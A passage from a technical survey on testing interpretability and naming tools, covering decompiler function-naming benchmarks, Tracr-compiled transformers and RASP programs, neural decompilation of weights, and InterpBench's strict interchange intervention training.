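Artuso and colleagues found a similar effect in malware. They trained one system from scratch on 61 samples from a single malware family, then tested it on other malware. Its F1 score was 0.870 on the gafgyt family but 0.194 on samples that antivirus labels assigned to no family. They attribute the high scores to code that malware authors share and to libraries built into the programs.

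A stricter test keeps whole projects apart. Benoit and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the Debian collection that Benoit and colleagues and the developers of XFL both used. The first keeps only the functions of each binary together, and the second keeps each project together. The third also tries to remove code that different projects share. They retrained every tool for the first two divisions and obtained these F1 scores:

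| Tool | Divided by binary | Divided by project | Shared code removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLens | 0.772 | 0.460 | 0.294 |
| SymLM | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.195 |
| XFL | 0.625 | 0.295 | 0.085 |
| AsmDepictor | 0.407 | 0.200 | 0.090 |

SymLM and AsmDepictor could process only part of the collection, so the figures are more comparable across a row than down a column. Every tool lost at least 40% of its score when tested on projects entirely absent from its training data.

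Even the project-by-project test included some very easy words. BLens scored 0.998 on "soap" and 1.000 on "curry", compared with 0.365 on "get" and 0.336 on "set". "Soap" refers to a web protocol that a test project shared with related projects in the training data, and "curry" is common in code from the OCaml compiler. The first two tests also gave every tool full marks for 20 standard functions that ordinary program analysis can identify. These accounted for 2,644 of the 23,875 functions in the project-by-project test, or about 11%.

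The third column is probably somewhat too low. Benoit and colleagues removed exact duplicates, then used words such as "soap" to find other shared code. To avoid deleting functions that contained such a word by chance, they deleted a function only if its name also occurred in the training set and the proposed name was at least partly right. Because this step deletes only full or partial successes, the true score on unfamiliar code may lie between the second and third columns.

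Differences between datasets could explain much of the gap between AsmDepictor's reported scores, even if neither paper contains an error. Won and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.715 on its developers' own dataset and 0.05 in a later comparison. Benoit and colleagues got scores of 0.407, 0.200 and 0.090 from a single collection by changing how they divided and filtered it.

Accuracy also depends on whether the training data covers a program's field. Zhang and colleagues tested their system, Epitome, after putting all versions of a program compiled from the same source on the same side of the train-test split, and it had an F1 score of 0.72. They then tested it on projects outside their dataset, using a separate accuracy measure that gives credit for partly correct names. Accuracy was between 43% and 53% for projects in fields that the training data covered, such as cryptography and databases,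 but 12% for projects in other fields. When they trained Epitome on SymLM's dataset, the corresponding figures were 48% to 54% and 23%.

A test can also be too easy because the input contains names that a stripped program would lack. The previous section described tests that used code decompiled with debug symbols. DIRE's test doesn't use such code, but in the examples that Lacomis and colleagues print, the function keeps its original name, which DIRE uses as a clue. In one example, DIRE had to name the variables in a function called `file_mmap`. Someone with a fully stripped binary would see a placeholder instead of that name.

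A language model's original training data may also include the test programs' source code, with its names, because most of these programs are open source. Won and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the models in their test relied on memorised code, since decompiled code with placeholders looks very different from the source. This is a reasonable argument against word-for-word recall, but a model could still recognise a well-known program from a distinctive message that it prints. Their sample input, for example, still contains the printed text "Enter two integers:". They also suggest that newer models may do better because their training data included decompiled code. Testing on software written after a model's training ended would be more convincing.

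### Optimised code and firmware

Most released software is optimised, so a test on O0 code may say little about real use. Won and colleagues trained seven open language models on 160,000 decompiled functions and tested them at each optimisation level. For variable names on x64, most of the models fell from an F1 of about 0.2 at O0 to about 0.05 at higher levels. Won and colleagues conclude that all the models do worse on optimised code, but their results for other processors are less uniform. These are the F1 scores of one of the better models, Qwen2.5:

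| Processor type | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x64 (64-bit PC) | 0.207 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| ARM | 0.214 | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.141 |
| x86 (32-bit PC) | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.093 |
| MIPS | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.067 |

Scores for function names did not fall in this way. On x64, Qwen2.5 scored 0.139 at O0 and 0.156 at O3. When the models worked from assembly code instead of decompiled code, their function-naming scores on x64 mostly rose with optimisation.

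Such comparisons are hard to interpret because optimisation changes which functions and variables are in the test. Zhang and colleagues found that Epitome did better on optimised ARM code, with an F1 of 0.733 at O3 and 0.675 at O0. They suspected that the many small, similar functions at O0, which inlining removes at higher levels, made Epitome less accurate. When they restricted the O0 test to match the functions in the O3 test, the scores were almost equal, at 0.764 and 0.766.

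The x64 result for variables needs the same caution. More than half of the variables that REBench counts at O0 are missing at O1. If the compiler moved simple counters and pointers into registers, the variables left on the stack may be harder to name. Won and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to lost clues in the decompiled code, which is also plausible, but they don't report a comparison of only the variables that exist at both levels.

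Won and colleagues also tested the models on 500 functions from the firmware (built-in software) of small ARM-based devices from several manufacturers. With Ghidra's output, the best F1 score for function names was 0.051. They suggest that the names were too specific to this kind of software. For example, `HAL_delay` is a common function on such devices but did not occur in the training data. Variable names were easier, and five of the seven models scored between 0.16 and 0.20.

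When Won and colleagues switched from Ghidra to IDA Pro, Qwen2.5's score for variable names fell from 0.187 to 0.018. They think the score fell because they had trained the models only on Ghidra's output. That can't be the whole explanation, because six of the seven models got better at function names after the same switch.

These scores come from seven small models, released between 2023 and 2025, with 13 to 15 billion parameters (adjustable weights) each. Won and colleagues excluded larger commercial models, limited the input to 1,024 tokens and compressed the models they tested to make them run faster. Some models lost points because they left out names the prompt had asked for or ran out of space before answering. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

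### What testers can repair with the source code

Most of these faults can be corrected because the source code is available. Lacomis and colleagues could separate familiar functions from unfamiliar ones, and Zhang and colleagues could compare the same functions at two optimisation levels. Alves-Foss and Venugopal could read the source alongside the machine code to work out why `integer_constant` had become five functions. A tester who knows the reason can accept the same name for all five, or leave four of them out. There is no equivalent of source code for checking a label such as "legal language" on an SAE latent.

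Compiler developers can also repair some of the debug information. After one of Assaiante and Di Luna's reports, a gcc developer changed a component that many optimisations share, and violations of the first rule fell from 282 to 131. The average share of variables whose values the debugger could show at O1, relative to O0, rose only from 85.6% to 86.3%, so the change fixed a specific fault but didn't restore most of the missing information. Nobody has a complete list of the information that a compiler could have kept, so Assaiante and Di Luna can find violations of their rules but can't say how many other avoidable losses remain.

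Even with the source, someone has to judge whether each proposed name is acceptable. The source lets a person check that `checksum_generic` computes a checksum, and so that "crc" is a sensible name, but people may disagree about cases like "copy file".

The hardest gap to close is that tests often leave out programs without symbols or source code. Won and colleagues left firmware without source code out of their main dataset because they could not score it. Artuso and colleagues used only malware samples that still had their symbols, 406 in all. Malware authors who strip their programs may also write them differently from those who don't, and testers can't check names in the stripped programs unless the source leaks, as Mirai's did.

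## Transformers compiled from written programs

An ordinary neural network has no source code that could leak, as Mirai's did, and settle an argument about a label. Researchers can get around this by writing a short program and converting it into the weights of a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this without training and records which part of the network holds each of the program's variables.

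### A three-line program in RASP

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 so that its operations would match what transformer layers can compute. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value per token. The built-in variable `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the positions. On the input "hello", `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

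Element-wise operations act on each value separately, so `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. In a transformer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer performs these operations, since it processes each token position on its own.

Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares positions in pairs and produces a grid of ones and zeros, where each row marks the positions one token reads from. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the selected positions in each row. If the variable has the values 10, 20 and 30 and a row selects the first two positions, the result for that row is 15.

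Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x a x b, the first line gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The second line makes each token select its own position and all earlier ones. The third line averages `is_x` over those positions:

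| Token | Positions it selects | `is_x` at those positions | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| x | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 |
| b | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 |

### From the program to the weights

Tracr turns this program into a transformer in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, which starts from `tokens` and `indices`, has a node for each operation, and ends at `frac_prevs`.
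2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance.
3. It translates each node separately. Element-wise operations become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them through the whole network.
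6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Until the last step, the network is represented in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension still has a name. Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly code.

The compiled `frac_prevs` network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input: which token is at each position, which position it is, and a few extras such as a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. After the network has processed x a x b, some of the dimensions contain these values:

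| Dimension | x | a | x | b | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Input |
| `tokens:a` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| `indices:0` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| `indices:1` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Input |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | First MLP layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Second attention layer |

Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. This program needs an MLP layer first, so the compiled network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

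The attention head has to read equally from the selected positions and ignore the rest. It gives each position a score, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score. By default, Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and unselected ones a score of 0. A special token at the start of the input gets 50, so that it receives nearly all the weight when no positions are selected, since the weights must still add up to 1. For the third token of x a x b, the three selected positions get a weight of almost exactly 1/3 each, and the start token's weight is smaller by a factor of e⁵⁰. The head uses these weights to average the values of `is_x`, which gives (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and writes the result into the `frac_prevs` dimension.

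### What the program settles

This compiled transformer is the closest thing in interpretability to a binary with debug symbols, because all three questions from the first section can be answered for its `is_x` dimension. The compiler's records identify the unit, the program's first line defines the computation, and the name the programmer chose provides the words to describe it.

The correspondence has gaps similar to those C compilers create. Tracr merges consecutive element-wise operations into one, so a program variable may not be represented in the network. The variable `prevs` exists only as one head's attention pattern, so it has no dimension.

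The compiled network can also contain values that the programmer never named. Lindner and colleagues' program sorts a list of different numbers by counting how many numbers are less than or equal to each one and using that count as its position. Tracr does the counting with an attention head that reads equally from the *w* selected positions and the start token. The head reads a value of 1 from the start token and 0 from everything else, so it outputs 1/(1 + *w*), which the next MLP layer converts to *w*. If three positions are selected, the residual stream holds 1/4 before this conversion, and the program has no name for that value. A tester would have to decide what counts as a correct label for it, as with the extra variables that a decompiler adds.

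### Variable names and labels

A labelling tool given inputs where `is_x` is high would find the letter "x" every time and would probably propose the label "the letter x". Few people would dispute that label, since it is close enough to the name the programmer chose.

The same label also fits `tokens:x`, which has the same values as `is_x` once the first MLP layer has run. The attention head in the next layer reads `is_x` but not `tokens:x`, so setting `tokens:x` to zero at that point would leave the output unchanged, while setting `is_x` to zero would make every answer 0. No score based on activations alone could tell the two apart, but a tester with the program knows which one the head uses.

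The name `frac_prevs` is less helpful because it leaves out what the fraction is of. The inputs that activate this dimension most strongly begin with unbroken runs of "x", so a tool given only those inputs might propose "repeated x". The label "the share of tokens so far that are x" would describe the computation better than either of these, but a test that looked for words from the programmer's name might give it a low score.

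In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 84 RASP programs, using networks that other researchers had trained to follow the Tracr circuits. They read the programs and wrote a note for each of 163 components, instead of using the variable names as the answer key. The programs made accurate notes possible, but the researchers still had to choose the wording. For the component that computes `is_x`, their note describes a feature "indicating whether the token at that position is x or not". An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the component detects whether the token is "x" and writes a binary feature into the residual stream. These two descriptions resemble each other more than either resembles `is_x`.

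The labels also cover a narrow range of subjects, because a RASP programmer has to write an exact test for every variable. That is easy for "is this token x?" and "where does this number go in the sorted list?", but nobody can write an exact test for legal language. Correctly labeling `is_x` therefore shows that a tool can describe a property with an exact definition, but many SAE latents have labels for properties that don't have one.

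### Recovering the program from the weights

The compiler's pairs of programs and networks can also be used to train a decompiler, which takes a network's weights and writes out the program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to do this.

The paper's abstract reports exact recovery for more than 30% of the test programs. In that test, the decompiler received the correct beginning of the program at each step and predicted only the next piece. When it had to continue from its own output, as in real use, it reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, but the share that computed the same outputs as the original rose from 41% to 73%. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that a decompiler given its own earlier lines can write later lines that fit them, even if it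 has departed from the original.

Exact recovery and equivalence differ because many programs can compute the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, the original and recovered programs apply different functions to a variable. One takes the absolute value, and the other replaces negative values with zero. The variable is a count, which is never negative, so both functions leave it unchanged. Tracr builds its MLP blocks from the values a variable can take, so the two lines should compile to the same weights. If so, no decompiler could tell which one the programmer wrote, just as nobody can tell from a binary whether the source had a `for` loop or a `while` loop.

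Other equivalent programs differ in ways that matter for labelling. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One checks for the pair with a single rule. The other works out separately whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current token is "b", then combines the answers. The networks that Tracr compiled from these programs gave the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters. But a tool that reported a unit for "the previous token is a" would be right only about the second network. Matching outputs are therefore good evidence that a decompiled program describes what a network does, but weaker evidence that it describes how the network does it.

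The decompiler also doesn't produce meaningful names. Thurnherr and Riesen's programs are random combinations of operations, with placeholders such as `var4` for the variables, and the decompiler's output looks the same. The researchers write that a person can need some minutes to work out what even a short recovered program does.

Later work has tried to recover programs from transformers that were trained rather than compiled. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained transformers similar to GPT-2 into a variant of RASP. Its method guarantees a program whose size grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a second stage has to simplify it. There is no original program to compare the result with.

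### Writing more programs

Thurnherr and Riesen's random programs rarely do anything useful. A benchmark of recognisable algorithms requires writing them in RASP, which is slow because programmers have to solve familiar problems in unfamiliar ways. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 such programs, some written by language models and the rest by hand. Most have between 3 and 10 RASP operations, and the longest has 43. The largest compiled network has 2.7 million weights.

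To check a program, Thurnherr and Scheurer ran it on 1,000 inputs and compared the results with those of an ordinary Python function. They then compiled the program and ran the same comparison on the transformer, because Tracr doesn't convert every valid RASP program correctly. GPT-4-turbo, one of the best models of the time, wrote correct RASP programs for 57 of 101 test tasks, with 20 worked examples in the prompt and five attempts at each task. It succeeded on 96% of the same tasks in Python.

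By late 2026, language models could set a transformer's weights directly, without RASP or a compiler. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents write code that set the weights of small transformers, with no training allowed. The agents saw their accuracy after each attempt and could revise. Claude Opus 5.5 made two runs at each of 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, and each of the 26 resulting networks got all 2,000 unseen examples right.

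Mehta and colleagues also tested whether a short description captured each network. An agent described the network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description and the task. The rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks were all 100% accurate too. This is weak evidence that the descriptions captured the networks, because Opus could already solve the tasks without one. The sizes are better evidence, since networks rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals on average, compared with 2,043 times as many for networks built without one.

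One of these networks has units closer to those that labelling tools are usually used on. It judges whether a film review is positive. The agent gave a neuron to each of 1,515 word patterns it had written by hand, and added an attention layer that detects an earlier negating word and reverses the positive evidence after it. The method is crude, but its accuracy was well above that of always guessing the more common answer. A tester could use these neurons to check labels about English words, which isn't possible with `frac_prevs`.

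Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks that models write in a single reply, without running any code. These networks are plain MLPs, not transformers. GPT-6 Astra's network for the video game Breakout has 20,486 weights, 815 of them nonzero. The researchers asked two models to translate it back into Python from its weights, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

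The two models also agreed on what the units do, and their account matched the design Astra had given: two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. When Goworek and colleagues withheld all information about the game, Claude Opus 5.5 still identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. This comes close to recovering source names from weights alone, but the model may have recognised Breakout because the game is so well known.

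When a model writes a network's weights, the answer key is that model's explanation. It resembles a programmer's comments more than debug symbols, because no compiler guarantees that it is accurate. For Breakout, the two independent translations provided a check on its accuracy, and a tester would need a similar check for each new network.

Other projects still use a compiler. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modifies ALTA, a 2024 compiler that turns program rules into transformer weights, so that a yes-or-no variable takes up one dimension instead of two. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Qwenputer, which compiles a computer into the weights of a trained language model. Testers could search networks like Qwenputer's for known components among ordinary ones, which they can't do with Tracr's networks.

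### Why compiled transformers are easy to read

Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, so looking at the residual stream one dimension at a time is enough to find the right units. Nearly all the weights are zero, and the rest show directly which variable feeds into which. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled models contain only the components the program needs, though often spread over more layers than necessary. By contrast, a trained network has many components irrelevant to any given task, and a tool can go wrong by giving them plausible labels.

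Rotating the residual stream makes the first of these problems harder. The network computes the same thing, but its variables now lie along directions that combine many dimensions, and a tool has to find those directions. Lindner and colleagues suggest this as a simple disguise, and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses Tracr models this way, changing the coordinates while keeping the algorithm fixed. Rotation still leaves no more variables than dimensions.

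RASP also restricts what the networks can do. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and many of its components make some tokens slightly more or less likely. A network compiled from a RASP program outputs one definite answer per position, and its attention heads either read from a position or ignore it.

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to write programs that do most of what trained networks do. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network's accuracy averaged 49.6%. Classifying each image by comparing it with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same design gives 96.7%.

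Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that compiled models are still suitable for testing interpretability methods, though not for developing them. They write that a method that can interpret Tracr's weights may fail on a trained transformer, but one that can interpret a trained transformer should also be able to interpret Tracr's weights. The second claim is doubtful because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, some methods might rely on properties that only trained transformers have. SAEs are a likely example, since an uncompressed Tracr model has no superposition for them to undo.

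### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by forcing the variables to share space. They took a compiled network with a residual stream of D dimensions and trained a single matrix W that squeezes it into a smaller number, d. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. All the other weights stay frozen. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

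L = L_out + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖²

The first term measures how far the compressed network's answers are from the original's. The second is meant to keep the computation the same at each layer. In it, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original network and ĥᵢ is that of the same layer in the compressed one.

W assigns each original variable a direction in the smaller space. If variable j has the value vⱼ and the direction wⱼ, then reading it back gives

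vⱼ(wⱼ · wⱼ) + Σ vₖ(wₖ · wⱼ), summed over all other variables k.

The second part is interference. It is zero if the directions are all at right angles to each other, which is impossible when D is greater than d. The network can tolerate some overlap between the directions of variables that are rarely active together, because their terms in the sum are usually zero.

For `frac_prevs`, the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. Lindner and colleagues looked more closely at a version with 8. In it, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had separate dimensions, and the dimensions for the letters "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need, were gone. The position variables, only one of which is active at a time, shared dimensions, as earlier work on superposition in much simpler networks would predict. `is_x` and `tokens:x` also partly overlapped,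 apparently because they carry nearly the same information. The earlier work had not covered this kind of overlap.

The compressed version of the sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, the variable for a number's place in the sorted list. The original network has a separate dimension for each possible place, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a single number. They concluded that the compiler's records were no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed network. A tester who relied on them would look for `target_pos` in the wrong form.

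Compression also leaves much of the model artificial. The layers, attention heads and frozen weights are still those Tracr constructed, so labeling neurons inside the MLP layers is almost the same task as before compression. The program is no larger, and its variables still have precise definitions.

### Tests of SAEs and automatic labels

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained SAEs on compressed Tracr models that reverse or sort a list. They wanted to measure superposition without knowing the features in advance. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation, their estimate of the number of features in use is

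F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, and less even shares give a lower F. F never exceeded the number of dimensions in these models, so Bereska and colleagues found no superposition. They think this is probably because the inputs aren't sparse, since a sorting program uses most of its variables on every input and those variables can't share dimensions without interfering.

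This finding and the overlap of position variables in `frac_prevs` could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. The programs were different, and a few variables can overlap even in a network that has no more features than dimensions overall. Either way, compressed Tracr models may contain too little superposition to be a demanding test for SAEs.

An earlier paper, O'Neill and Bui's *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), used SAEs to find which attention components belong to a circuit. Its tests included four Tracr models, one of them `frac_prevs`, and the method got a perfect score on all four. The method compares examples in which the circuit is active with examples in which it is not. A Tracr model does only one thing, so its circuit is always active. O'Neill and Bui therefore had to create the inactive examples by zeroing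 the vectors that the program uses and adding random noise to the ones it doesn't use. The SAE only had to detect which vectors had been zeroed, since those were the correct answer. O'Neill and Bui say that good performance was to be expected on such a simple task.

Neither of these studies checked verbal labels. No one appears to have published a test that trains SAEs on compiled transformers, has a language model label the latents, and compares the labels with the program's variables. The closest is Khan and colleagues' benchmark, in which an agent is given the components of a circuit and must say what each one does, but it uses networks trained to follow Tracr's circuits rather than the compiled networks.

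On that benchmark, the best agents chose a component's correct role from five general categories 79% of the time. Their written descriptions did worse, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counted. The agents ran on models from early 2026, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models have appeared since.

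Khan and colleagues also ran the coding agent Claude Code, without their step-by-step procedure, on 31 of the tasks. It described the overall task correctly as often as their agent did with the same model, about 77% of the time. But it altered the network's activations to test its explanation in only 15 of the tasks, and in four it never loaded the network and worked out what the program did from the sample inputs and outputs.

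## Transformers trained to follow a known circuit

The networks in Khan and colleagues' benchmark follow Tracr's circuits, but their weights come from gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that also train ordinary networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain how to make such networks. They train a new transformer until chosen parts of it can replace the parts of a compiled network whose circuit is known.

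The alternative is to test methods on circuits that people have found by hand in ordinary networks. The best-known is the circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". Gupta and colleagues replaced the activation of one component at a time with its activation on another sentence, and counted how often GPT-2's answer changed. Replacing a component in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, but some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. Replacing the first layer's MLP, which the circuit's discoverers had not studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. A method that correctly reported this MLP would lose points if it were scored against the circuit found by hand.

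### Training by swapping activations

Gupta and colleagues' training method relies on interchange interventions. The experimenter runs a network on a base input but sets one component to the value it takes on a different input, the source. In the compiled `frac_prevs` network from the previous section, suppose the base is "a a b" and the source is "x x x". Swapping in the source's values changes `is_x` from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1, and the output changes in the same way. If a component of a trained network computes `is_x`, swapping in its values from the source should have the same effect on that network's output.

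Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns this requirement into a loss. Let H be the target model, here the compiled network, and N the network in training. The experimenter decides in advance which component or components of N, written Π(V), will play the part of each variable V in H. Training then minimises

L_IIT = Σ Loss( H[b; V ← s], N[b; Π(V) ← s] )

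summed over pairs of a base input b and a source input s. The notation H[b; V ← s] means the output of H on b when V has the value it takes on s. The loss is cross-entropy if the outputs are categories and squared error if they are numbers. A second term, the behaviour loss, compares N's output without any swap to the correct answer.

A network can satisfy both terms and still not follow the circuit. In an example adapted from Gupta and colleagues, the target is 3x + 2 and the network adds up three components:

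N(x) = A + B + C, where A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x

Only A belongs to the intended circuit. B and C cancel out, so the network is right for every x. These are its outputs on x = 1, with and without values from a run on x = 4:

| Swap | A | B | C | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A from x = 4 | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B from x = 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

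IIT swaps only components that correspond to something in the target, so it never makes the swap in the last row. Both losses are zero, even though B and C affect the output.

Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss. If U is a component with no counterpart in the target, and y_b is the correct answer for b, this loss is

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, N[b; U ← s] )

With squared error, swapping B gives a loss of (8 − 5)² = 9, so training moves the network towards weights for which B and C no longer affect the output. Gupta and colleagues call the whole procedure strict interchange intervention training. In its original form, the algorithm takes a pair of inputs, picks one variable and one unused component at random, and updates the weights three times, once for each loss.

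The strictness loss still allows an unused component to contribute a constant. If A = 3x, B = 2 and C = 0, A alone no longer computes 3x + 2, but the network still passes every swap. Taking A from x = 4 gives the correct output, 12 + 2 = 14, and swapping B or C changes nothing because both are constant.

### What the benchmark contains

InterpBench has 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues describe 85 of them as based on Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) also count 86 networks, but they describe 84 as based on programs and the other two as based on versions of the IOI task.

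Each MLP in a compiled network corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the trained network, and each attention head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The trained networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads in the trained networks are not part of the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main tests until two measures reached 100% on held-out data. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the trained and compiled networks give the same output after the same swap. The second, its strict version, is the share of cases in which swapping an unused component leaves the output unchanged. Training used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs and usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

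The target doesn't have to be a RASP program. For the IOI network, Gupta and colleagues wrote a three-step circuit by hand. One head finds the first position of a repeated name, the next passes this information on, and the last raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. They assigned each step to an entire layer of a six-layer transformer, so its ground truth is coarser than that of the other networks.

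In most of the networks added later, swapping unused components leaves the output unchanged slightly less than 100% of the time. The figure is 99.62% for the network that counts how often each token occurs. Strict training can also fail. Tan and colleagues tried it on 30 more TracrBench programs and checked whether each trained network reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Twenty-one networks failed and one program took too long to compile, which left eight.

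The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded one network as defective and 48 as duplicates, each of which had the same circuit as one of eight others. Many of the duplicates probably come from TracrBench programs that square, cube, or take the sine of every number in a list, because Tracr can compile any of these into a single MLP layer.

In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reviewed the networks that were public at the time. They found that some tasks did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five the most robust, including `frac_prevs`.

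### Whether the trained circuit is the true one

Gupta and colleagues checked the circuits by swapping one component at a time and measuring how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 main networks, swapping any circuit component changed essentially every output. No component outside a circuit changed more than 9% of outputs, and most changed none. In networks trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuits often had large effects.

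In the network that returns its input unchanged, at least one component of the official circuit had no effect on the output, yet a method that left this component out would lose points.

These results show that training succeeded, but they come from the same kind of intervention used in training. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test with mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over the dataset. The result was almost the same, and ablating components outside the circuit again changed at most 9% of outputs.

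Zero ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero, gave different results. The second main task with numeric output is to subtract the share of closing tokens so far from the share of opening tokens. In that network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs, and zeroing at least one outside component changed all of them. In a network that detects spam, zeroing the circuit's own components changed no outputs, while zeroing an outside component changed up to 10%.

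Constant contributions could explain much of the effect of zero-ablating components outside the circuit. In the network that adds A = 3x and B = 2, replacing B with its average has no effect, but setting it to zero changes the answer for x = 1 from 5 to 3. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with large zero-ablation effects had small activations that varied little. They did not understand the role of some exceptions, such as the last MLP in a network that counts words by length. They write that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

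A harder test removes everything outside the circuit at once. If the circuit does all the work, the network should still give the right answers. These are some of the results:

| Task | Accuracy with mean ablation | Accuracy with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (`frac_prevs`) | 0% | 13.1% |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Return the input unchanged | 63.2% | 63.4% |
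| Reverse each word, with exceptions | 83.7% | 54.8% |
| Classify emojis as positive, negative or neutral | 100% | 100% |

Gupta and colleagues count a numerical answer as wrong if it moves by 0.05 or more, which partly explains the poor result for `frac_prevs`. With mean ablation and a tolerance of 0.25, its accuracy rises to 84.1%. But the answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so 3/4 would then count as correct when the answer is 1/2.

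They also point out that ablating many components together can give a network activations unlike any it had in training. This explains the result better for zero ablation than for mean ablation. If the components outside the circuit were constant, each would equal its own average, and mean ablation would change nothing, however many it replaced. So some of them must vary with the input. Perhaps each one shifts the answer by less than the tolerance, but together the shifts exceed it.

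The 3x + 2 example has the opposite problem. Swapping B alone shows that it matters, but swapping B and C together gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which is the right answer. A tester therefore needs to ablate components both separately and together, and the joint test shows that several InterpBench circuits are incomplete. They are still much better ground truth than the hand-found circuit in GPT-2.

### Ranking methods that look for circuits

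Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare methods for finding circuits automatically. When the circuit isn't known, researchers usually judge such methods by faithfulness, which is how well the network performs after they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the worse of two proposed circuits can score higher on faithfulness.

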